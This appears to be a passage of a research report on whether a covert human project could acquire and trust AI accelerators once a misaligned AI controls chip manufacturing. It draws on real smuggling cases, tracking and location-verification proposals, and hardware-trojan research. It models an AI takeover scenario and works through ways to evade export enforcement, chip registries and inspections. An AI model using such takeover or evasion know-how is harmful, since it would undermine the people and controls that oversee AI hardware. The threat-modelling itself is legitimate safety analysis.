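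| English, Kelly and Zheng | Orders for 1,250 servers, all of which failed | Accused in March 2026; prosecutors had until June to file formal charges |
| Owner of a California technology company | Over $300 million of servers | Arrest in October 2026 |

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, and the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Nvidia. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the California arrest.

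Some smuggling attempts have failed. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes the case against Tommy Shad English, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, most of them with restricted chips, on behalf of false buyers in Thailand. One company's compliance checks blocked the order. The group then tried to buy another 500 servers, but that deal also failed. In the Tampa case, US authorities stopped two shipments after 400 A100s had reached China.

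So ordinary checks stop some attempts before any chips move. Epoch AI leaves known failures off its list because it wants to know how many chips arrived, so its total is little help in estimating the chance that any particular attempt will succeed. That chance would matter a great deal to a covert project, which might get only one or two attempts.

Prosecutions have also been slow. According to the indictment, the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before charges were filed. A project that obtained its chips early in such a scheme could finish a year-long training run before anyone was arrested.

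### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

In all of these cases, someone diverted finished chips. A covert project might also try to have new chips made under another customer's name, and something very similar has happened at TSMC.

In 2020, US rules cut off Huawei, a Chinese technology company, from TSMC's advanced factories. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, and found a computing die that TSMC had made. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order appeared to match the die. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. In January 2025, the US added 16 companies in China and Singapore to the Entity List, several of them with Sophgo in their names, according to the official notice on govinfo.

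The method apparently required no theft or tampering inside the factory. A foundry makes whatever pattern its customer sends and normally judges whether an order is legal partly by who the customer is. If a company other than the real buyer places the order, the foundry can make a forbidden chip while its records show a permitted one, and the dies leave the factory as an ordinary delivery.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, cited government sources in 2025 in reporting that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. An Ascend 910B has roughly a third of an H100's arithmetic speed. If every die had become a working accelerator, together they would equal over 600,000 H100e, about as much as Epoch AI's median for all the chips smuggled through 2025. They would add to the smuggled total, because CNAS counts Ascend chips from TSMC separately.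 The real contribution was probably smaller, because some dies fail in packaging and each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory.

This is the closest precedent for getting new silicon out of a fab that is not supposed to supply you, but TSMC was deceived, wanted the business, and had little reason to study the design for signs of its true owner. CNAS cites a Reuters report that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more, which would give it a reason to check more carefully. An entrenched AI that ran the fab could read every design file and recognise an AI accelerator from its layout, whoever had ordered it. The dies used a 7 nm process, so at Level 1 (control of only the leading-edge fabs and EUV) a project might still be able to place such an order with a fab run by people.

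Huawei sold its accelerators, so TechInsights could obtain one, open it and find the TSMC die. A covert project that kept all its chips for itself would not expose them in this way.

### Why smuggling worked

US enforcement was weak compared with the smuggling it was meant to stop. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the controls, had a total budget of $191 million in 2025. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, more than double what BIS spent on export enforcement in a year. The enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even though BIS gained many new duties in 2022 from the chip controls and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

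BIS is now growing. Gerut reports that Congress has approved another $44 million, and that the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 posts for 2027, which would double the workforce for export controls. CNAS has proposed requiring that BIS be notified when restricted chips change hands, and software that would let owners prove where their chips are. Past smuggling rates may therefore overstate what smugglers could achieve in the future, even against human officials.

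High prices gave people a reason to take the risk. Epoch AI says restricted hardware can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. One dealer reportedly sold chips worth about $50 million for $103 million, and another arranged an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, the covert project's low requirement of 1,500 H100s would cost $75 million, and 40,000 would cost $2 billion. Money should still attract sellers under an entrenched AI, as long as they can spend it without having to explain its source to the AI.

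The money also attracted plenty of intermediaries. Every diversion case that Epoch AI knows of went through at least one. They let a buyer in China avoid dealing with Nvidia or Supermicro directly, but each of them is also a potential witness, as Sun's plea agreement shows. Suppose a project used five brokers who each had an independent 25% chance of being caught and could each lead investigators to it. Its chance of staying hidden would be:

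0.75⁵ ≈ 24%

The 25% comes from Epoch AI's detection rate, which measures a share of chips and not the risk to a single broker, so the result is only an illustration. It suggests that a project should deal with very few people, even if that means buying fewer chips. China's many separate buyers did not have to make this choice, because the arrest of one buyer's broker did not harm the others.

The Chinese state's tolerance may be the hardest of these conditions to replace. Selling US-restricted chips is legal in China, so dealers can advertise them, companies can install them in ordinary data centres, and repair shops can fix them. US officials can punish the people who sent the chips but cannot easily get the chips back. In the Supermicro case, the alleged buyers lost a supplier but kept the servers.

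At Level 1, China or another independent state might offer a covert project the same protection, though it would probably want control of the chips in return. At Levels 2 and 3, there may be no such state. The project would then need to keep its chips hidden for as long as it used them, and could still lose them all if a broker were arrested a year after delivery.

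## Could smuggling work against an enforcer that runs the supply chain?

Smugglers kept getting chips into China even after US investigators caught some of them. A covert project would find this harder because a single discovery could end it, and its opponent would own the factories and the sales records. The project might still manage a small purchase, but a large one would probably fail unless it happened before the adversary finished counting chips.

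### How a covert project differs from a smuggler

| | Smuggling to China | Covert project |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | A country where the chips are legal | Hidden sites, perhaps with no friendly state anywhere |
| Money | Ordinary companies that can pay openly and earn the cost back | Money that the project has to hide, with no income from the chips |
| Helpers | Many separate groups that can lose members | A few people, any of whom could expose the rest |
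| Cost of exposure | A shipment or a supplier | Possibly every chip, and the people too |
| What the enforcer can see | Little after the first sale | At Level 2, every recorded sale |

The last row may be the biggest change. In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, explains that BIS, the US export-control agency, has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export. BIS's limited resources and a trail through many countries and companies make stopping smuggling almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. US authorities have secretly put location trackers in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).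 An AI that owned the companies handling the chips could trace them by reading those companies' files.

The adversary could also shut down the legal market. The big diversion cases relied on a company that could legally buy chips and allegedly lied about where they would go. If the adversary supplied only data centres that it ran itself, nobody could pose as a legitimate customer. It might put this off in the early years, because refusing all other customers would damage the economy it still needed and reveal who was in charge.

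Money is a smaller obstacle, though the middle requirement of 40,000 H100e could cost over $1 billion at smugglers' prices. A sympathetic owner who donated servers would leave no payment to trace, but few people own enough of them.

### One discovery can be enough

Suppose the project needs n shipments, and the adversary has an independent chance p of noticing each one. Then:

chance that no shipment is noticed = (1 − p)ⁿ

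The middle requirement is about 16,000 B300s, which the project could move in 50 shipments of 40 servers each. If each shipment has a 25% chance of being detected, the chance that all 50 go unnoticed is 0.75⁵⁰, or about 6 in 10 million. If each has a 2% chance, it is 36%. Both detection rates are only illustrative, with 25% again taken from Epoch AI and 2% representing a very careful smuggler or a careless enforcer.

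A state-backed buyer facing the same 25% risk would lose 12 or 13 shipments on average and have a better than 99% chance of receiving at least 30. Enforcement that barely slows a country could therefore almost guarantee that a secret project fails.

Fewer shipments improve the odds a great deal:

| Shipments | All unnoticed if p = 25% | All unnoticed if p = 2% | Value of p that gives even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
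| 1 | 75% | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 24% | 90% | 13% |
| 10 | 6% | 82% | 7% |
| 50 | 0.00006% | 36% | 1.4% |

Larger shipments are easier to notice. Merging ten shipments into one helps only if the merged shipment has a lower risk of detection than the ten combined. That means a risk below 94% if each small shipment carries a 25% risk, or below 18% if each carries 2%. With five shipments, each would contain 400 servers and need a site with around 7 megawatts of power. The buyer would have to explain that site to the seller.

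A smuggler who needs only the low requirement of 1,500 H100e avoids most of this difficulty. That takes about 600 B300s, which two of the original 40-server shipments would supply with a few to spare. If each shipment has a 25% risk of detection, the chance that both go unnoticed is 56%. At a 2% risk, it is 96%.

The formula also assumes that the risks are independent, which they probably aren't. If every shipment uses the same trick, they all depend on whether the adversary knows it. Suppose p is equally likely to be 2% (the adversary doesn't know the trick) or 48% (it does). The average is still 25%, but the chance that all 50 shipments go unnoticed rises from 6 in 10 million to 18%, nearly all of it from the 2% case. A project would therefore do better with one method it had good reason to trust than with a variety of mediocre ones.

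Links between shipments can also make detection more likely. An adversary that compares records might ignore one odd delivery but become suspicious by the tenth. If each shipment carries a constant 2% risk of detection, the chance of getting all 50 through is 36%. If the risk starts at 2% and grows by 0.2 percentage points with each shipment, that chance falls to about 3%.

The project could survive some discoveries by dividing itself into cells that don't know each other, so that a lost shipment leads investigators to only one middleman. If it survived 80% of discoveries, a 25% risk of being noticed per shipment would become a 5% risk of ruin, and the chance of surviving 50 shipments would be 8%. That is far better than the 6 in 10 million chance if every discovery ended the project, but still poor. Cells would also do little to stop an adversary from searching harder once it knew that somebody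 was collecting chips.

### What full tracking would involve

The most detailed plans for tracking AI chips come from people who want to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for governments to check on each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns many of these ideas into a draft treaty. Both papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An AI that took over a tracking system built for such a treaty could use it against its builders.

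Tracking would begin at the factory. Companies would register their fabs with a central authority, whose inspectors would count output, audit stock, interview employees and watch through cameras. Under the draft treaty, monitoring covers the computing dies, high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging and final assembly. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think the monitoring is manageable because fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips.

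Each finished chip would then go into a registry. Under the draft, the registry would list the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number of all chips in any group with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Countries would update it at least every 90 days. They would have to announce a transfer 14 days in advance and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. A project that hid registered chips for two years would have to go undetected through about eight updates as well as the original shipment.

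Scher and Thiergart rate several parts of this as highly feasible. They estimate that governments could set up an ownership registry and start counting chips in data centres within a year, and that within two years they could jointly monitor everything entering or leaving those data centres. These estimates are rough and depend on world leaders treating AI chips almost as seriously as nuclear materials. An entrenched AI that already owned the companies would not need a treaty to get this access.

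Scher and colleagues also rate how useful different methods would be to a government looking for groups of chips inside its borders. The table shows some of their ratings, with a dash where they gave none.

| Method | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain and sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Physical inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
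| Interviews and other human intelligence | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – |
| Monitoring of electricity use | Somewhat useful | – | – |
| Monitoring of the black market | – | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| Sting operations | – | – | Very useful |

If the project split 40,000 H100e among ten or twenty sites, each site would be closest in size to the middle column. At that size, old purchase records or a technician who talked would be more likely to expose the project than satellite imagery.

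This fits Scher and Thiergart's main argument that governments should track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. They estimate that a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use. Around 500 data centres in the world already have more than 10 megawatts, and most data centres do no AI work. Twenty hidden sites of that size could train a model together. Chip factories, by contrast, are few and hard to replace. Scher and Thiergart think a search might find sites with more than 50,000 chips, while the later treaty paper suggests that intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000.

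This means a covert project may find it easier to hide chips than to get them. But the MIRI papers are about cheating by a powerful state that can spend billions of dollars and choose who hosts the inspectors, who need permission to enter. A covert project would have far fewer resources, and an entrenched AI could enter any building it controlled, so it might find sites that a government could hide from foreign inspectors.

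Scher and Thiergart also warn that many tracking methods could fail once AI systems match human experts, because a state could put perhaps 100,000 of them to work on evading the rules. In this scenario, the enforcer would have most of that AI labour and could use it to check every invoice against every delivery, which no human agency can do.

Informants would also help the enforcer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering them rewards, modelled on a US financial whistleblower programme that has paid out over $2 billion since 2010, and asylum for them and their families. It also suggests sting operations against owners willing to sell or rent chips to a secret project. If one seller in ten were a decoy, a project that bought from five would have a 59% chance of avoiding every decoy. MIRI researchers expect people to report hidden chips because they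 fear dangerous AI, but under an entrenched AI that fear would be a reason to protect the project by keeping quiet.

### Location checks in law and in products

A registry can record where a chip should be, and location verification can test whether it is there. In the leading method, servers at known places send a message to the chip and time its reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret digital key, so that another machine can't answer for it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

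greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server receives a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Someone could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem closer. This makes the method harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise, according to IAPS's think-tank study *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Using several servers can narrow down the chip's location.

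The secret key is the weak point, because anyone who extracted it could have a different machine reply from the approved location. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 has such a key but doubt that it would withstand an attack by a very capable state. They expect secure location checks to take two to four years to develop. IAPS is more hopeful about a software-only version, which it considers feasible and fairly cheap in the near future, but it applies a lower standard because it has ordinary smugglers in mind.

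CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares timed replies with stock-management software, video inspections and other methods, and concludes that timed replies backed by physical inspections are the best option. They would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs at a feasible price, but they have "significant shortcomings" that CSET thinks have had too little attention. The paper recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, a role the adversary would hold at Level 2.

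A dissenting article in Tech Policy Press, *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale because it would need vast infrastructure and international cooperation, and because even a correct location does not reveal who is using the chip. A server in Singapore might belong to an American cloud company or be working for a Chinese customer. This second objection is weaker if the enforcer is an AI that owns the cloud companies and can look at their customers' accounts.

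No US law required these checks as of mid-November 2026. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require security mechanisms on advanced chips before export and make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that this version treats inspections as one option among several and describes them only as "periodic", so a smuggler might have time to move chips before a visit. Rehman has no legal training, but the concern is reasonable because the alleged Supermicro smugglers had time to prepare replica servers for inspections.

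In November 2026 Congress was considering the bill and two others on chip security for its annual defence bill. Nvidia's industry association had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's own staff had privately told him the requirements were feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

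Some existing products already help track chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia would not say whether the product could prevent smuggling. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* advertises a separate service for exporters. Both products depend on customers who want to know where their chips are.

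A covert project could defeat any location check by keeping its chips offline. The check would then show only that a chip had stopped replying, not whether it was broken, unplugged or stolen. Knowing which country a chip is in helps against smuggling to China, but an entrenched AI would care about a hidden chip in any country. It would therefore learn more from a chip's failure to reply than from its location, and would have to send someone to investigate.

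### Why the count would not be perfect

An AI's oversight is weakest at physical inspection. It can compare millions of records in seconds, but the records describe objects that people or machines have to count, move and test. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that companies used to send employees to watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination, which was expensive and open to abuse. Accounting for millions of chips at every stage is hard. Cameras and robots would make this easier, but an AI that relied on human workers would need at least some of them to report honestly.

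Every wafer produces some faulty dies, so a factory insider could mark good dies as bad and take them out with the scrap. Suppose a factory spends a year supplying dies for 541,000 B300s per quarter, the number Nvidia sold in one quarter of 2025. Each B300 contains two large computing dies, so the project would need 32,000 dies for the middle requirement. If the true yield were 80%, stealing that many would lower the reported yield to 79.4%, a change small enough that an outsider might well miss it.

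The factory's owner could fairly easily catch the theft of working dies marked as faulty. About 3% of the dies marked as faulty would work, so if the AI retested a random 100 before anyone could remove them, it would have a 95% chance of finding at least one good die. These figures are illustrative, since companies rarely publish their yields, but they suggest that the theft would stay hidden only if the owner didn't check the waste. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would in principle close this gap by treating every broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

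Stolen dies would also need memory and packaging, whereas a good accelerator marked as faulty is ready for use. An insider who tests finished accelerators could therefore be more useful than one who tests dies. Such theft would work best in small amounts over a long time, and it would take more than one person if different workers test the chips and destroy the rejects. The Taiwanese case suggests that requiring a second person's approval offers little protection if the two are colluding.

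Honest mistakes in the chip registry would also help hide thefts. If the registry listed 10 million chips and one entry in 1,000 was wrong because somebody had mistyped a number or moved a server without reporting it, the adversary would have 10,000 mistaken entries to check. Thefts would make up only about 6% of the suspicious entries if the project had taken 600 B300s to meet the low requirement, but more than 60% if it had taken 16,000 to meet the middle one. Ordinary errors could therefore hide the smaller theft for a while, but not the larger one. Each visit would also correct some errors, leaving fewer to hide the thefts.

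The largest gap is the chips that companies sold before tracking began, which Scher and Thiergart note nobody has tracked centrally. Old sales records would be little help in finding chips that were later resold. New firmware could add location checks to older chips, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install it. Scher considers groups of about eight H100s too small for any known method to find reliably. The draft treaty lets groups of up to 16 H100e stay outside monitored buildings, partly because finding them all would be so hard.

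A project could try to use that exemption. It would need 94 groups of 16 H100e to meet the low requirement, or 2,500 to meet the middle one. The treaty would forbid linking them for training, but an unregistered group could run agents or generate data without any link. An AI enforcer would have no reason to keep an exemption that MIRI wrote partly to spare hobbyists. It could order everyone to hand in their chips and reward people who reported their neighbours, but it would still have to find the owners who refused.

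### The chances at each level

At Level 1, buying chips could still work because people would still run the resale market. A project that needed 1,500 H100e could try to buy them all from one or two sellers with a whole batch of servers. Meeting the middle requirement in secret would be much riskier, since even today's weak enforcement might notice one shipment in 50. At that size, the project's best chance would be a friendly state that could shelter it if it were discovered.

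At Level 2, large-scale diversion of new chips would probably fail because the adversary could stop selling to outsiders, compare factory output with deliveries, and retest scrapped chips. A corrupt insider might still supply a few dozen or a few hundred chips. Meeting the low requirement this way seems possible but unlikely, and meeting the middle one would require a serious failure in the adversary's tracking of chips.

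Timing would matter more than skill at Level 2, because the registry would take time to build. Scher and colleagues' plan allows one day to find every site with more than 10,000 H100e, ten days for those above 1,000, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the smallest groups that the treaty covers. Nobody has tested this timetable, and it assumes that governments have prepared. But an entrenched AI could prepare too, so a project that began buying after the takeover might have only weeks to collect a large batch. Buying the chips beforehand, while dealers still sold them openly, would be much safer.

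At Level 3, a false record would not be enough, because the adversary would also see the truck, the payment and the building that had started to draw several megawatts. Someone might still get a few servers out in a private van and run them in a workshop, where they could support a small number of agents. At three servers a trip, collecting the 75 B300 servers needed for 1,500 H100e would take 25 trips, and an enforcer watching the roads might discover any of them.

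## Could chips made under an adversary's control be trusted?

A project that smuggled new accelerators out of the adversary's supply chain would be running hardware the adversary had built. Whoever designs or makes a chip can hide a function in it, called a hardware backdoor, that later lets them spy on the chip, alter it or disable it. Security researchers call a malicious circuit that creates such a backdoor a hardware trojan. An AI that noticed a secret buyer might even let the sale go through and supply altered chips, since they could lead it to everything else the project owned.

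The maker can also control a chip without any hidden circuit. A modern accelerator typically checks at start-up that its firmware carries a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. This check, called secure boot, prevents both hackers and the chip's owner from installing their own firmware. An AI that took over Nvidia would have the key, so it could write new firmware that even chips sold years earlier would accept. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how rival states could check on each other's AI projects, lists this signing power among the problems with an untrusted chip designer. The study suggests revoking the old key, but a covert project could more simply refuse all updates.

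### What a hidden function could do

A backdoor could report where a chip is or what it is doing, shut the chip down, or make it calculate wrongly. Cutting the machine off from every network would stop only some of these attacks.

| Attack | Does it need a network connection? | Would isolation stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting location or activity | Usually, though radio or electrical signals could carry a little data | Mostly |
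| Shutting down on command | Usually, though a command could arrive hidden in data | Mostly |
| Shutting down on a timer or when a licence expires | No | No |
| Corrupting calculations | No | No |

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a legitimate and openly disclosed reporting tool, already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia plans to require it at neoclouds outside the US (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Software hidden from the owner could send similar data, but it would need a route out of the building. Keeping the accelerators off the internet removes the easiest one. Baker and colleagues, discussing how to stop a guarded computer room from leaking secrets, write that equipment can also leak information through wires and electromagnetic waves, and that blocking the waves may take a large metal cage.

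A project with several sites can't isolate them completely, because the sites have to exchange training updates. A separate, trusted computer could encrypt the updates and send them in equal-sized messages at fixed times, which would leave the accelerators few ways to signal to an outside observer.

Isolation also blocks most shutdown commands. But a malicious circuit can stay dormant until particular conditions trigger it, and the trigger could be in the data. For example, an AI could place a rare string of characters in public text that the project was likely to download for training. A simpler method, which requires no message, is a timer circuit that counts a chip's operating hours and stops the chip after 1,000.

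A chip that gives wrong answers could do more damage than a dead one, because the project might keep using it. Large training runs already suffer from silent errors, so a small team could easily mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. Ruining a run this way would be fairly easy, but planting a particular hidden loyalty in the new model would probably be much harder, since the AI would have to design the circuit before it knew what model or code the project would use. Firmware would work better for this if the AI could keep changing it, which is another reason to refuse firmware updates.

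### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The best-known accusation of this kind concerns the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. According to the English version in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It did not name the experts or describe a specific flaw.

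Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give "anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). It made a longer case in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The company also pointed to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found flaws in it that could have let other people tamper with the system.

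Nvidia and Beijing both had other interests in the argument. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China, and Beijing had a reason to object whether or not the H20 had a backdoor, because US lawmakers had recently proposed tracking exported chips. No public evidence shows that the H20 had a backdoor. But outsiders can't confirm a denial like Nvidia's without examining the design and the finished chips, and a company under an AI's control would presumably issue the same denial.

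Within two weeks, Beijing was urging Chinese companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). This was China's public response even though it has large laboratories and could have taken apart as many H20s as it liked. A covert project with few other sources of chips might not be able to avoid chips it distrusts.

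### Controls that governments might require

Nvidia's argument against kill switches is stronger here, because an AI that took over the company would control any switch already in Nvidia's chips. Baker and colleagues describe one proposal, offline licensing, in which a chip slows itself down unless it regularly receives signed confirmation that its owner is following the rules. Someone could deliver this licence on a drive, so the chip would never need to go online. Keeping such a chip offline would therefore not protect it, since it would slow down as soon as its last licence ran out.

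Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could abuse this power, and mention requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, but that would not help if one AI controlled all the parties. They also doubt that current chips could enforce a lock reliably. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies, and Nvidia's GPUs lack a separate security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the technologies it and AMD use to protect data and verify firmware. Such weaknesses might let a project break a lock on a chip made by today's companies, but an entrenched AI would have the time and talent to build a stronger lock.

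US legislators have moved away from the idea of locks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) called for a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Huizenga (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, proposed text that does not direct the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, a limit on where a chip will work, or a location check that needs new hardware, though it doesn't forbid any of these features. Rehman expected Congress to release the final text of the defence bill, which may include the act, in December 2026.

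### How small can a malicious circuit be?

Designers build most of a chip's logic from standard cells, ready-made groups of transistors that each do one simple job. Swapping a few cells for others of the same size can change what the chip does without adding anything to it. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues note in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) that one factory employee with access to the design files could make such a swap, and the rest of the factory would produce the altered chip as usual.

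Their work builds on a 2023 experiment by Puschner and colleagues, who introduced a few cell replacements into each of four chip designs, from 90 nm down to 28 nm. They then looked for the replacements by comparing electron-microscope images of the chips with the design files. All the replacements they missed, and most of their false alarms, were in the 28 nm chip.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images to find out whether a better microscope would solve the problem. Their new way of comparing cells caught every one of the original replacements. But they also found pairs of cells that look almost identical from the back of the chip and do opposite jobs. For example, one cell might pass a signal on unchanged while the other reverses it. The smallest node had markedly more of these pairs. The researchers used them to design a backdoor for Ibex, a small processor core. The backdoor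 gives a program privileges it should not have, and this kind of inspection can't detect it.

AI accelerators use much smaller transistors than any of these four chips, so imaging them is probably harder, though four chips are too few to establish a trend. Designers can avoid the look-alike cells with little downside, but that only helps if the designer wants others to be able to check the chip.

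These researchers also assumed that the attacker could only swap cells from the factory's standard library. They conclude that no defence would be practical against an attacker with essentially no restrictions. A factory could, for example, change the doping (the small amounts of other elements that determine how a transistor behaves) without altering any visible shape. Some microscopes can detect such changes, but scanning a whole chip with them would be costly and difficult. An AI that owned the factory would have this freedom even at Level 1, where people might still run Nvidia and send the factory honest designs.

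### What checking would cost

Technicians inspect a die by polishing or etching away one layer at a time and photographing what is underneath, which destroys the chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

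A rough calculation gives a sense of the time involved. A large AI die covers about 800 square millimetres. If each pixel is 5 nm wide and the microscope records 10 million pixels a second, one layer takes:

(8 × 10¹⁴ nm² / 25 nm²) / 10⁷ pixels per second ≈ 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, or 37 days

Chips can have up to 100 layers, so one microscope would need ten years to image a single die at that resolution. The upper layers have coarser wiring and would take less time. Baker and colleagues propose taking a separate chip for each layer and imaging all the layers at once. That could use up 100 chips, a sixth of the 600 B300s in the low requirement, and it would need many microscopes. They also suggest scanning only the most sensitive part of the chip, such as its security module, but an adversary could then put the backdoor somewhere else.

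Finding nothing in a sample does not clear the batch either. A foundry can make a second set of masks and alter only some of the chips, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out. If the foundry altered a share f of the chips, and the project destroyed n of them at random and could recognise every alteration, then:

chance of finding at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

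If 1% of chips were altered, the project would have to destroy about 300 for a 95% chance that at least one of them was an altered chip. If 0.1% were altered, it would have to destroy nearly 3,000, almost a fifth of the 16,000 B300s in the middle requirement. Altering so few chips would do little to help the AI disable the whole hoard, but a single chip that reported its location could expose a site.

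Inspectors also need something to compare the images with. If the AI controls the designer as well as the factory, the design files may contain the backdoor, so a chip that matches them perfectly could still be compromised. The project would have to check the design too. Engineers can in principle prove mathematically that a circuit does only what it should, but Baker and colleagues describe this as laborious and hard to apply to complex hardware. Inspectors could instead compare the images with those of a chip known to be clean, which engineers call a golden chip. An H100 made before the takeover could serve as the golden chip for a later H100, but not for a new model. Comparing the two chips' power use would avoid destroying either, but a small malicious circuit may change power use too little to detect.

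Splitting manufacture between factories addresses the problem at an earlier stage. One factory makes the transistors and another adds some of the wiring, so neither has the complete design. In *TPAD*, Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015) developed a method that works with either split or ordinary manufacture. It adds circuits that check the chip's results against randomised codes while it runs. They tested it on real chips that could imitate trojans and found that it could slow the chip by close to zero. The method has to be part of the chip's design, so it can't protect a smuggled B300. A project with its own design would also need a factory outside the adversary's control, and at Level 2 there would be none.

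Running the same calculation on unrelated hardware is more practical. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing results from different suppliers' devices, and note that this catches backdoors that activate without coordination. Under Level 2, one AI would control every supplier and could make all their chips give the same wrong answer, so at least one of the machines should date from before the takeover.

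Repeating every calculation would double the computing needed, but matrix multiplication has a cheap check, known as Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose an untrusted chip multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C. A trusted chip picks a random list of n numbers, x, and tests whether:

A × (B × x) = C × x

The multiplication takes about 2n³ operations and the check about 6n², so for n = 8,000 the check needs roughly 2,700 times less arithmetic. The actual saving would be smaller, because the trusted chip has to receive all three matrices. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the test has to allow small differences, and an adversary could hide small errors within that allowance. Still, a modest number of old chips could catch large errors in the work of many new ones.

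### Before and after the takeover

Chips made before the takeover avoid most of these problems. Nobody designed them to serve this adversary, and most need no licence to keep running. They may still have ordinary security flaws, which the AI could look for in the design files. It would also inherit any backdoor that a government or company had added earlier. But exploiting an old flaw usually requires sending something to the chip, so isolation and frozen firmware protect an old chip much better than one whose maker anticipated both defences.

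The project would have to decide which chips were old enough to trust. If the AI had helped to design chips or write firmware before anyone knew it was misaligned, the cutoff would be earlier than the takeover. Otherwise, the cutoff for circuits could be a little later than the takeover, because production takes months and some chips that left the factories just afterward would have circuits that people had already checked and printed. Even the first of these chips could carry firmware written after the takeover, so the project would want to replace it with an older signed version, if the chip still accepted one.

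Ownership history would matter as much as age, since an adversary could relabel new chips as old and sell them through decoy sellers. Chips kept by one owner since 2024 would be safer than chips from a dealer with an old invoice. A chip sent back to the manufacturer for repair after the takeover should count as new.

The rest of the server needs the same care. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which draws on interviews with over 100 specialists, warns that China could compromise many of the components it makes for US data centres, for surveillance or sabotage, and that moving their production to the US would take years. The report argues for a better-protected national project, and much of its evidence comes from unnamed insiders. But the risk would be greater if an AI owned the component makers, so a project should also stock old network cards, processors and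 power supplies.

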